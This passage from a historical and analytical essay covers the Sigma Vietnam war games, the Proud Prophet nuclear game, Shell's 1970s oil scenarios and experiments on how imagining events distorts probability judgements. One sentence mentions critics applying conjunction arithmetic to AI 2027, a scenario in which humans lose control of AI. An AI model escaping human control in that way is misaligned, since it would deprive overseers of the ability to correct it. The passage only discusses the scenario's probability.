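Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran the Sigma series of games on the growing war in Vietnam. Sigma I-64, played from 6 to 9 April 1964, tested how well American strategies would work if the war escalated. According to the Hoover Institution's record, the game had three teams of about 15 people and two rounds of moves, and umpires used their own judgement to decide the results. A second game followed in September. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that each game in the series took almost 1,000 hours of work. The players included Bundy, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

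The American teams kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into submission, hoping to destroy important targets, weaken morale and eventually bring down the government in Hanoi. The bombing failed in every game. In 1962, the team playing the communists explained that it meant to win even if this took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing. The lesson of that game was that American troops sent to Vietnam would be there for some time. Another lesson, from Sigma I-64, was that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public.

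These warnings turned out to be right, but officials in 1964 had some reason to question them. The umpires decided how much damage the bombing did and how well North Vietnam coped with it. LeMay complained that they gave too little weight to airpower. As head of the Air Force he had an interest in saying so, but he was right that an umpire's opinion of bombing is not a test of it. The game's director wrote in 1964 that North Vietnam could probably withstand whatever damage South Vietnam could then inflict by air and commando raids, but that was little evidence of what American bombers could do.

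The games were better evidence about Americans, because the umpires' rulings on bomb damage did not make the players act as they did. Different groups of senior officials, under different rules and in different scenarios, kept choosing to bomb and had no good answer when the enemy did not give in.

Some of the players took the warning seriously. CIA director John McCone and Undersecretary of State George Ball recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". President Johnson nevertheless began a sustained bombing campaign in March 1965, which lasted until 1968 and did not force North Vietnam to give up.

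Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and reached Johnson, though Johnson may have heard about them in a conversation that nobody wrote down. The two men best placed to tell him about the games, McNamara and Bundy, were among those who trusted them least. McNamara thought the games paid too much attention to human emotions and too little to calculations of damage, and Bundy also dismissed them.

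Ellsberg (1970) suggested in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* that some officials saw pressure on North Vietnam as a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American threats had worked. That success was real, so it was bound to persuade them more than a failure in a game. The games also offered no attractive alternative. If bombing would fail, Johnson had to choose between accepting defeat and fighting a long ground war, and he was running for election in 1964.

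A game can make people consider a disaster, but it cannot make them believe the umpires or give up a policy they already prefer. Unlike the officials who had stopped thinking about an attack on Hawaii before Pearl Harbor, the Sigma players spent days thinking about how bombing North Vietnam could fail, and several of them still supported the bombing.

### Proud Prophet

By the early 1980s American strategists had proposed many ways of fighting the Soviet Union. Some wanted to fire a few nuclear weapons as a demonstration, or to fight a limited nuclear war in Europe. Others suggested killing the Soviet leadership, attacking Soviet bases in the Far East, or sending NATO armies into Eastern Europe. Andrew Marshall, the former referee at RAND, now directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He suggested setting up a group to help the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, choose between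 these proposals. The group decided to test them in a game and asked Schelling to help design it.

Schelling told Weinberger that senior leaders were badly unprepared for the decisions these strategies would require. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs agreed to play in secret. Weinberger feared that players who expected embarrassing publicity would make different choices. Each morning Phillip Karber, the group's director, went to the Pentagon or used a secure telephone to tell the two men what had happened and get their decisions.

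More than 200 people took part, in Washington and at military bases around the world. They used real top-secret war plans and had about as much time to react as they would in a war. After a first day of play on 2 May 1983, the main part of the game began on 13 June and covered twelve days of an imaginary war.

The Soviet team mobilised its troops under cover of a training exercise and then attacked West Germany with conventional, chemical and biological weapons. By the fifth day NATO's northern line was close to collapse. Weinberger authorised the use of 11 small nuclear artillery shells to stop the advance. The Soviet forces paused and then fired nuclear shells of their own.

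At first both sides used nuclear weapons only near the front, and it seemed they might keep to this limit. But they gradually attacked along more of the front and began using aircraft and missiles to attack airfields and bridges farther back. Each side used a simulated hotline to explain that its strikes were limited, but the other did not trust the messages. After a week of nuclear strikes, they had destroyed Paris, London and every major city in Germany and Poland, even though they were aiming at military targets. The organisers estimated that the explosions would have killed half a billion people, and that at least as many would have died later from radiation and hunger.

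Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, described Proud Prophet in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) and credited it with changing American policy. By his account, officials lost interest in controlling a nuclear war step by step, dropped several of the more aggressive proposals, and concentrated instead on conventional forces and on reinforcing Europe quickly. His claim is more plausible than it would be for the Sigma games, because the defence secretary had made the decisions in the game himself and did not need anyone to pass on the results.

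The timing of other decisions makes it doubtful that Proud Prophet ended official belief in controlled nuclear war. President Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, before play began, although some accounts list it among the changes that followed the game. His secret guidance of 1981, the government's most important document on the subject, required American forces to be able to prevail in a long nuclear war. It stayed in force until President Clinton replaced it in 1997, 14 years after the game.

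The government released part of its report on the game in December 2012. The report lists the organisers' aims, which included exposing players to difficult decisions and finding opportunities to end the war. These aims are evidence of what Weinberger was supposed to learn, but they don't show that he changed a policy because of it. The game may well have strengthened his doubts about limited nuclear war. We would need a memorandum or revised plan that refers to the game before crediting it with the broader shift, and nobody appears to have published one.

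### Limits of games as evidence

Officials in the Berlin games found it hard to start a nuclear war, while the players of Proud Prophet could not stop one, probably largely because the games opened in different situations. Berlin players could back down and lose little, whereas NATO's commanders in Proud Prophet faced defeat within days, much like the players who used nuclear weapons in Pauly's sample. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Naval War College war games* reports that researchers at the college drew a similar conclusion from their own games, that modern wars are hard to start but very difficult to stop, and that a nuclear war is even harder to start.

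Designers can therefore influence the answer by choosing where the game begins, and the control team can influence it with every ruling. Air University's *Exercising Armageddon* notes that many current military exercises either steer players away from a nuclear exchange or effectively end when one begins. Their players get no practice at the decisions that both sides failed to handle in Proud Prophet. RAND's later "Day After" exercises avoided this problem by starting after the disaster.

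The small number of games is another problem. In his memorandum on the Berlin game, Nitze warned that a single experience could not prove much and asked players not to take the actual course of events too seriously. Nuclear weapons were used in two of Pauly's 26 games, so the underlying rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. That range assumes that the games were independent, although the same institution ran them, and it applies to games at MIT, not to real crises. Proud Prophet, a single game, showed that limited strikes could lead to general war even when both sides said they wanted to limit them, but it could not show how often this would happen.

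Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, describe a dilemma for game designers. Critics call games with loose rules unscientific because nobody can repeat them exactly, but the strict rules that make a game easier to repeat also stop players from exploring any possibility the designer left out. Later researchers looked for a compromise. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, recorded the play and designed their game so that they could change one factor and run it again. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) describes a single crisis game that its organisers ran in several parts of the world over two years to compare how people behaved.

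In the 1980s RAND replaced the players with computer programs, called Sams on the American side and Ivans on the Soviet side. This made the games easy to repeat. But the programs' rules became so complicated that military staff could not interpret or control them, and the government stopped using the system as a practical tool. The social scientists had made much the same complaint about the mathematicians' game 30 years earlier.

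Human players pose a different problem because they know that nobody will die. This could make them reckless, or unusually careful if their colleagues or superiors are watching. In a survey of people who had played the MIT games, 50 of 77 still described their emotional involvement as extreme or intense. But strong feelings do not guarantee realistic choices, since a player may be trying to win the game or impress the others.

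*Beyond the Black Box* (1987), a thesis on strategic war games, proposes treating them as "synthetic history" and interpreting them as a historian would. A historian studying Proud Prophet would ask why each side distrusted the hotline and what message it might have believed. The answers could improve a real hotline even if the rest of the game was unrealistic. But Americans played the Soviet commanders, so the answers could only suggest what to ask about the real ones.

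## Shell's oil scenarios, 1967 to 1973

Planners at Royal Dutch/Shell adapted Herman Kahn's scenarios for business. They found, as in the Sigma games, that people could hear a warning without changing their plans. By the early 1970s the planners expected that oil would soon stop being cheap and plentiful, and they had to find a way to make the company's managers act on that forecast.

### How scenarios reached Shell

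In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system for planning the whole business, from oilfield to petrol station, six years ahead. The same year it asked Ted Newland, a company veteran, to start Long-Term Studies. Newland recalled that Shell put him in a cubicle on the 18th floor and told him to think about the future, without much idea of what it wanted from him (Wilkinson and Kupers, *Living in the Futures*, 2013). He began with a study of the year 2000.

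*Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) traces Shell's first scenario exercise to 1967, when Newland and Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, went to the Hudson Institute. Kahn led the exercise, which tested whether the oil industry could keep growing forever and produced two scenarios. In one, which Shell called the Belle Epoque, there was no general shortage of raw materials, and multinational companies dominated world trade by the end of the century. In the other, the World of Internal Contradictions, producing countries restricted the supply of oil, Western governments responded by regulating the industry, and the big oil companies declined and died as the coal companies had. Shell later paid to take part in a Hudson study of the corporate environment that began in 1969, according to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017).

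Wack also tried the method with his French team. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how they built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured its national companies. Each scenario pointed to an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and the exercise didn't help anyone choose between them.

Around 1971 Jimmy Davidson, Shell's head of planning, brought Wack to London to win the attention of the most senior executives. Newland and his colleague Henk Alkema had sent those executives their first oil-price scenarios by the middle of that year.

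### Why the first scenarios had no effect

By then several of Shell's long-range studies agreed that the world, which had long had more oil than it could sell, would soon have almost no spare capacity. Most of the additional oil would have to come from the Middle East, where governments had good reasons to limit production. Many of the producing countries belonged to the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960.

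The planners wrote four scenarios in 1971. The first continued the company's existing plan. Wack thought a set of scenarios needed a "surprise-free" one like this, because managers would feel threatened and reject the whole set if none of it reflected their own outlook. In the second, producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, when a price agreement signed in Tehran was due for renegotiation. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took some of oil's market.

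Top management found nothing wrong with these scenarios but saw no way to act on them. Wack sums up the usual reaction as "So what!" He did not think the managers were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. But for those decisions they had geological theory and comparable sites to go on. The scenarios gave a range of outcomes and no basis for judging between them.

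Wack's team therefore tried to separate what was still uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. Wack called the settled consequences "predetermined elements" and gave the example of a heavy monsoon over the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that floods will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days after that.

To find them in the oil market, the team looked at each producing country and asked what its government would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but already expected more money than it could usefully spend. If it pumped the 20 million barrels a day that oil companies hoped for by 1985, it would have to keep the surplus income in banks, where it would lose value to inflation, so it would do better to leave the oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but the planners expected its reserves to start shrinking in the late 1970s,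 after which it would gain more from higher prices than from higher production. Wack remarked that Shell would have done the same in Iran's position. Meanwhile, Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year, and American production of natural gas had stopped rising.

### The three miracles

In September 1972 the planners showed top management six new scenarios in two families. The A scenarios began with a disruption of the oil supply, which the planners considered the most likely outcome and expected in about 1975. In the B scenarios, the world somehow had enough oil.

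| Scenario | What happens | The planners' view |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Private companies deal with the disruption | Possible |
| A2 | Governments step in to deal with it | Possible |
| A3 | Nobody solves the problem and an energy crisis follows | Possible |
| B1 | Ten years of slow growth hold down demand | Implausible, since a boom was starting and voters would not accept the unemployment |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions and the world muddles through | Artificial, but useful for testing strategies |
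| B3 | Supply rises to meet rapidly growing demand | Requires three miracles |

B3 was the future most managers were already planning for, in which Shell would keep drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers. The planners wrote down everything that would have to happen for it to come true, rather than simply telling the managers it was wrong.

The first miracle was geological, because the necessary reserves would have to be found in every oil-producing region at once. Shell's exploration staff thought the chance was 30% in any one region, but very small for all of them together. With five independent regions, for example, it would have been about 1 in 400. The second miracle was political, because every major producer would have to use up its oil at whatever rate customers wanted. The third was that there would be no war in the Middle East, serious accident or unexpected rise in demand,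 since there would be no spare capacity to make up for it.

Some invented numbers show why this was persuasive. Suppose each miracle has a 30% chance and the three are independent. The chance that all of them happen is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, which leaves a 97.3% chance that at least one fails. A manager might find each condition fairly believable and never multiply them. (Psychologists later studied a related error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events more probable than one of its parts.)

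Ordinarily, someone who predicts an oil shock has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Wack's argument put the burden of explanation on the people who expected business as usual. The argument holds even if the conditions are not independent. If the three miracles always happened together or not at all, the chance of all three would be 30%, and disruption would still be more than twice as likely as business as usual.

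The argument has a gap because B3 was only one of the ways to avoid a disruption. If there was a 20% chance of slow growth, as in B1, and the miracles were needed only when growth was fast, the total chance of avoiding trouble would be 20% plus 2.7% of the remaining 80%, or about 22%, roughly eight times the figure for the miracles alone. Wack's team argued against B1 and B2 separately, but relied on judgements about politics and the economy that a manager could reasonably dispute.

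An analyst can also make almost any future look impossible by dividing it into enough conditions. The planners' own story of a disruption in 1975, caused by a particular negotiation, would have failed the same test. The comparison is fair only if it sets one specific future against everything that might happen instead.

### From agreement to action

Top management responded by extending scenario planning to Shell's central offices and larger national companies. It also decided to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. The planners then presented the scenarios to the next level of managers, in long meetings that seemed to go well. But over the following months, the planners found that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were preparing for a disruption.

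Wack wrote that most studies of the future were less efficient than a vacuum cleaner, which produces mostly heat and noise. He decided that he had been wrong to aim for a document that would look good when people later compared it with events. Managers act on a picture of the world built up over years of experience, and a report will not change what they do unless it changes that picture.

In 1973 the planners dropped the B scenarios and treated the disruption as the normal case, comparing Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Since many executives were enjoying the boom and did not want to stop expanding, the planners also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. A new oil facility took about 5 years to bring into service and about 15 to pay off. Managers could use the phantom scenarios to work out how much Shell would regret preparing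 too early.

For example, suppose, again with invented figures, that a new refinery would earn $40 million if growth continued and lose $100 million if the disruption came first. Building would then be the better bet only if the chance of disruption were below 40/140, or about 29%. A manager who does this calculation can see a reason for caution without believing the planners' forecast.

The planners also told each group of managers how the disruption would affect its work. They warned exploration and production managers that Shell was about to lose most of its concessions, the agreements that gave it access to other countries' oil. They told refinery and tanker managers that they would soon be in a low-growth industry, where a company that built too much could no longer count on demand catching up within a year or two.

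### The 1973 oil shock

After war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in October 1973, Arab producers imposed an embargo over Western support for Israel. According to *The man who saw the future*, in strategy+business, the planners had warned that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13. Wack claims only that management was ready for the event "if not the timing", and says the planners did not know when the shock would come or how high prices would go.

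Shell's planners had expected a negotiation in 1975 to trigger the rise in oil prices, but a war triggered it in 1973. Their work was still a considerable achievement because its main conclusion did not depend on the trigger. They had argued that the market was too tight to absorb any serious interruption and that the producers would benefit from holding back oil. In those conditions, many different events could have set off a rise in prices.

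It is much harder to establish what Shell did with the warning. If Wack's dates are right, the planners showed top management the disruption scenarios only 13 months before the embargo. Wilkinson and Kupers give a later date, January 1973, for a set of six scenarios, and say that two more about an energy shortage followed nine months later, which would be around the time the war began. New facilities took about five years to build, so Shell had time to postpone or cancel projects but not to finish many new ones.

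Shell was already more decentralised than its competitors, and Wack says that it gave its national companies more freedom to make their own decisions, which helped them adjust faster after the shock. strategy+business reports that Shell began making everyday savings again after neglecting them during the years of rapid growth. Some later accounts credit the scenarios with gains of billions of dollars from selling, converting or not replacing refineries.

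None of these accounts traces a particular refinery, tanker order or oilfield to a scenario. Wack gives a more specific example, but it comes from 1981. Other oil companies were stockpiling after the start of the Iran-Iraq war, while Shell sold its surplus oil before prices collapsed. To show that a scenario caused such a decision, a historian would need evidence such as the minutes of a meeting at which managers changed an investment and gave the scenario as a reason.

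### Did Shell do better than its rivals?

Shell's reputation for foresight comes mostly from people who worked there and from business journalists who admired them. Shell's anniversary book (2013) describes Wack urging executives to give up a worldwide belief in an infinite supply of oil. According to strategy+business, *Forbes* magazine called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the industry in the late 1960s because of its weak finances, and Shell later became one of the two companies that pulled ahead of the rest.

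The other company was Exxon, which managed this without Wack's team. All the big oil companies made very large profits when prices rose, whether or not they had foreseen the rise. At least one competitor had seen a similar danger. Andersson mentions a 1967 study in which BP expected OPEC to constrain supply. Even strategy+business says Wack and Newland thought everyone in the industry knew change was coming in the Arab world but nobody was prepared to act on it. If so, any advantage Shell had came from taking the danger seriously sooner. The scenarios were meant to bring this about, but it is very difficult to measure.

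Wilkinson and Kupers found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events, including the oil crises of the 1970s, better than other companies did. They are unlikely to have overlooked a good example, because they interviewed almost every surviving member of the early teams and had good reason to defend the method. One of them had worked on Shell's scenarios and the other had been a Shell executive.

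Fosbrook goes further and calls any direct link between scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable. Fosbrook argues that business magazines of the 1990s and 2000s made Wack into a visionary, helped by stories about his interest in Eastern mysticism, because readers wanted to believe that a gifted person could see through uncertainty. Fosbrook also notes that General Electric was experimenting with scenarios by 1967 and still lost a great deal of market share in the 1980s. Neither company's record proves or disproves the method, but people tell Shell's story far more often.

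### Whose interests the scenarios served

Andersson, who worked through Wack's papers in Oxford, raises a different objection. She argues that Shell used the scenarios partly to influence how others saw the future of oil. In the late 1960s OPEC began to argue that oil was a limited resource and that its price should reflect this. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used computer models to argue that natural resources would limit economic growth. Both arguments gave governments a reason to take control of oil away from companies like Shell. In Andersson's view, Shell used scenarios to describe an attractive future without such limits, in which large companies kept the world economy stable.

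The evidence is strongest for OPEC. Shell gave its first scenarios to British and American officials to alert them to the danger from OPEC. Its planners concluded from the 1967 exercise that the company should cultivate governments more carefully. They also studied how producing countries differed so that Shell could exploit the differences. Wack presented his comparison of Saudi Arabia and Iran as a way to understand what each would do. Andersson found that Shell also expected such differences to break up OPEC eventually.

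Shell's first scenario exercise came five years before *The Limits to Growth*, so the Club of Rome's report cannot be why Shell took up scenarios, though it could have affected how Shell used them later. Wack insisted, correctly, that production would fall short for political reasons and "not because of a real shortage of oil", which is also what one would expect from a company that wanted to reject the idea of physical limits.

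Like the RAND study of bomber bases, Shell's warning could be both accurate and useful to the organisation that gave it. An official in 1972 could have checked the planners' figures on spare capacity and demand, and accepted the warning without accepting their view that the oil companies should remain in charge.

Andersson also provides some of the best evidence connecting scenarios to investment. From 1974 the planners interviewed managers across the company to persuade them to look for oil outside OPEC. They were also interested in Africa, particularly the Niger Delta, although Nigeria belonged to OPEC. But by then the high prices and loss of concessions that followed the shock had given every large oil company a reason to look elsewhere. The papers in Oxford come from the planning side, and many have no author or date, so they are better evidence of what planners recommended than of why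 Shell drilled a particular well.

### From extreme futures to plausible ones

The 1973 shock made scenario planning famous, and former Shell planners carried it to other organisations. Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s, helped found Global Business Network, a consultancy that taught the method to large companies. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report that estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed followed or derived from Shell's process. In a survey by the consulting firm Bain, 65% of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011.

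As the method spread, it moved away from Kahn's interest in extreme events. At first Wack let his team consider any future they could not rule out by logic, but this produced too many. Shell cut its sets from six or seven scenarios to three in the mid-1970s. Managers given three tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the company usually wrote two. It also tried to avoid pairing a good future with a bad one, reasoning that people learn nothing from the good one and do not want to think about the bad one. Andersson disagrees, finding that Shell's scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of free markets with a chaotic one run by governments.

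The planners had practical reasons to favour plausible futures. Wack compared a scenario to bread for a goldfish, because it has to be within reach. An executive who thinks a story is absurd will stop listening, and a company can prepare for only a few futures at once. But what people find plausible depends on what they are used to, and Schelling had blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on planners who mistook the unfamiliar for the improbable. A planner who removes every future that managers find hard to believe may remove the one they most need to see. Shell still says that its scenarios encourage leaders to consider events that may be only remote possibilities. Yet three developments within a few years of its 2007 energy scenarios did not fit the model behind them: the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom, and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear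 disaster.

Including an unpleasant scenario does not guarantee that anyone will prepare for it. Art Kleiner, who wrote the strategy+business article, helped an internet provider imagine four futures at the height of the dot-com boom. Three were great successes. In the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. Kleiner could not get the group to take Gruel seriously, although preparing for it would have meant little more than saving some cash and spending less. Investors did stop funding internet companies, and the provider no longer exists.

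Shell's own managers also largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and the company nearly shut down its scenario operation at least three times. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, argue that scenarios became established at Shell only after senior leaders took more responsibility for them and the company trained its staff and redesigned its planning system. They add that the later scenarios had far more influence, though they were perhaps less farsighted.

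### What recent research finds

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) review recent work on the method in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. They cite studies in which scenario planning led people to choose more flexible strategies, consider more of the factors that affect a decision, and trust one another more. These are real benefits, but a company could gain all of them and still make no more money, or be no better prepared for a disaster. The reviewers are also advocates of scenario planning, and one of them directs an institute devoted to it.

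They also describe less encouraging research. Belinda Wade and colleagues examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that had used scenarios to assess climate risks. Many treated the work as a formality. Most gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios, and only some could point to a change in their investments or risk management. Their assumptions about temperature also differed so much that investors could not easily compare the companies, and a company could choose the scenarios that made it look safe.

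A study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which trains astronauts and runs human spaceflight, describes something closer to Wack's experience. In 2005 its new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, partly because many of them thought it unrealistic that private companies would fly people into space, and wrote their own versions based on the centre's existing role. Over the following years, however, the centre formed partnerships with industry and adopted much of the idea they had rejected. The scenarios may have prepared it for this change, but private spaceflight was growing quickly and might have forced it to adapt anyway. One of the study's two authors had worked at NASA for more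 than 30 years and led the research as an insider.

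## Experiments on how imagining a disaster changes judgement

Kahn, Wack and the designers of crisis games assumed that people would take a danger more seriously after working through how it might happen. Psychologists began testing similar ideas in the 1970s, mostly on students and with events much less frightening than nuclear war. They found that imagining an event usually makes it seem more likely. This effect could correct the neglect Schelling described, but it could also make people afraid of things that will almost certainly never happen.

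To tell whether imagining a disaster has improved someone's judgement or distorted it, we need to know how likely the disaster really is. Suppose a briefing raises an official's estimate of an attack from 0.1% to 2%. The briefing has corrected a serious mistake if the true chance is 2%, but caused one if it is 0.1%. Nobody knows the true chance of most catastrophes, so psychologists have usually looked for contradictions in people's answers or asked about events with known frequencies. Some have measured people's estimates, while others have measured how much people worry or what they do, and a change in one of these doesn't always change the others.

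### Imagining an event

Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that students who had imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than students who had imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season match, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record.

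Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but this made no further difference. He attributed the results to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If he was right, a scenario can raise readers' estimates even when its reasons are poor. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that Carroll's students knew they were imagining the event, so calling a scenario hypothetical does little to prevent this effect.

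In 1982 the psychologists Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter got similar results with events that would affect the participants themselves. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think that event more likely. The researchers also asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and gave others only a written description of its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. This is unusually good evidence that imagining something can change what people do, although buying a pleasant service is very different from preparing for a disaster.

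Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In an experiment first published in 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, 2012). Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them, but those who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

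This is close to Schelling's explanation of Pearl Harbor, that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. It also means an exercise can backfire. If an official tries to picture a war that begins with a failed satellite and cannot see how the failure would lead to war, he may leave more confident that such a war is unlikely. A scenario writer can avoid this by working out the intermediate steps, but that introduces a different error.

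### Adding detail

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in 1983. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely. Another judged how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because relations are suspended in both. But the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

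They called this error the conjunction fallacy. The same forecasters thought a 30% fall in American oil consumption was less likely (0.22%) than such a fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%). In a separate study of 245 students in Canada, one group put the chance of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%. The other group put the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood at 3.1%.

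The two groups' answers could not both be right, but these experiments do not show which was wrong. Different people answered the two versions, so no forecaster contradicted himself. Those who judged the break in relations on its own may not have thought of Poland, where the government had imposed martial law seven months earlier, and the added detail might have corrected that oversight for the other group. If the true chance of a break was 1%, the people who read the longer version were closer to it.

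The extra detail seems to persuade people because it suggests an obvious cause or motive. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the figure fell to 29%. Students also thought a businessman under investigation was more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed an employee for any reason. A scenario writer who explains why each government acts as it does, as Kahn recommended, adds this kind of detail.

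A long scenario contains many such links. Suppose a story reaches disaster in ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chances multiply, as they did for the three "miracles" in Wack's oil scenarios, so the chance of all ten is:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

The whole story has a chance of about 11%, but a reader who found every step convincing might think it was 80%. Critics have used this arithmetic against AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which humans lose control of AI.

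However, the 11% covers only that particular story, and the disaster could happen in other ways. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people who judge probability from scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over those that could come about in many unlikely ways. An official who reads one vivid scenario may therefore overestimate its probability and still underestimate the overall chance of disaster.

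People make fewer of these errors when the question makes the overlap obvious. In one version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many out of 100 men fell into each group, about 25% made the error. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that the ambiguity of the word "probability" caused much of the fallacy. Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed with each other, then ran experiments together with Barbara Mellers. In 2001 they reported that asking about numbers of people did not reliably eliminate the errors. A planner can still ask, "In how many of 1,000 possible futures does this happen?"

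### Breaking an outcome into parts

Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a more general explanation, called support theory, in 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. The important assumption is that a description gains support when someone breaks it into parts, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make the possibilities more vivid.

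For example, suppose the support for a crisis ending peacefully is 6 and the support for "war" is 2. The judged chance of war is 2/8, or 25%. An analyst then replaces "war" with "a deliberate attack or an accidental war", and each part has a support of 1.5. Their combined support is 3, so the judged chance of war rises to 3/9, or 33%, without any new evidence.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Some estimated the share of deaths from natural causes, while others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. The students also estimated the share from unnatural causes, either as a whole or divided into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

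| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole category | Sum of estimates for its parts | Approximate true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Breaking the category into parts raised students' estimates for both natural and unnatural causes. Their estimates for natural causes had been too low and became more accurate, while those for unnatural causes had been too high and became less accurate. The method therefore helps when people underestimate a danger but makes their estimates worse when they already exaggerate it.

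Naming a specific danger can also raise the amount people say they would pay for protection. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. The average was $14.12 for cover against terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples can lower an estimate, so that death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" seems less likely than death from disease. A planner who illustrates a general danger with unusual scenarios could therefore make it seem less likely.

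The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts also judge events more likely after imagining how they could happen. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists estimated the chances of several futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and worked through scenarios leading to them. They raised their estimates for so many of the futures that the probabilities added up to more than one, even though only one of the futures could happen. Experts who drew on many ideas generally forecast better than those committed to a single theory, but they were more prone to this error because their open-mindedness made each scenario easier to believe.

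One remedy is to scale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If an expert gives three mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 50%, 40% and 60%, dividing each by the total of 150% gives about 33%, 27% and 40%. This makes the answers consistent, but whoever wrote the list of futures still influences the result. An analyst who splits war into five categories and leaves peace as one will tend to get a higher total for war.

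Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow also asked experts to look back at the Cuban missile crisis. Those who first considered in detail how it could have ended violently gave violent endings higher probabilities. These higher estimates might well have been more accurate, because people who know how a crisis ended tend to think other endings were very unlikely. The experiment could not show whether they were, since the crisis happened only once.

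### Stating the risk over a longer period

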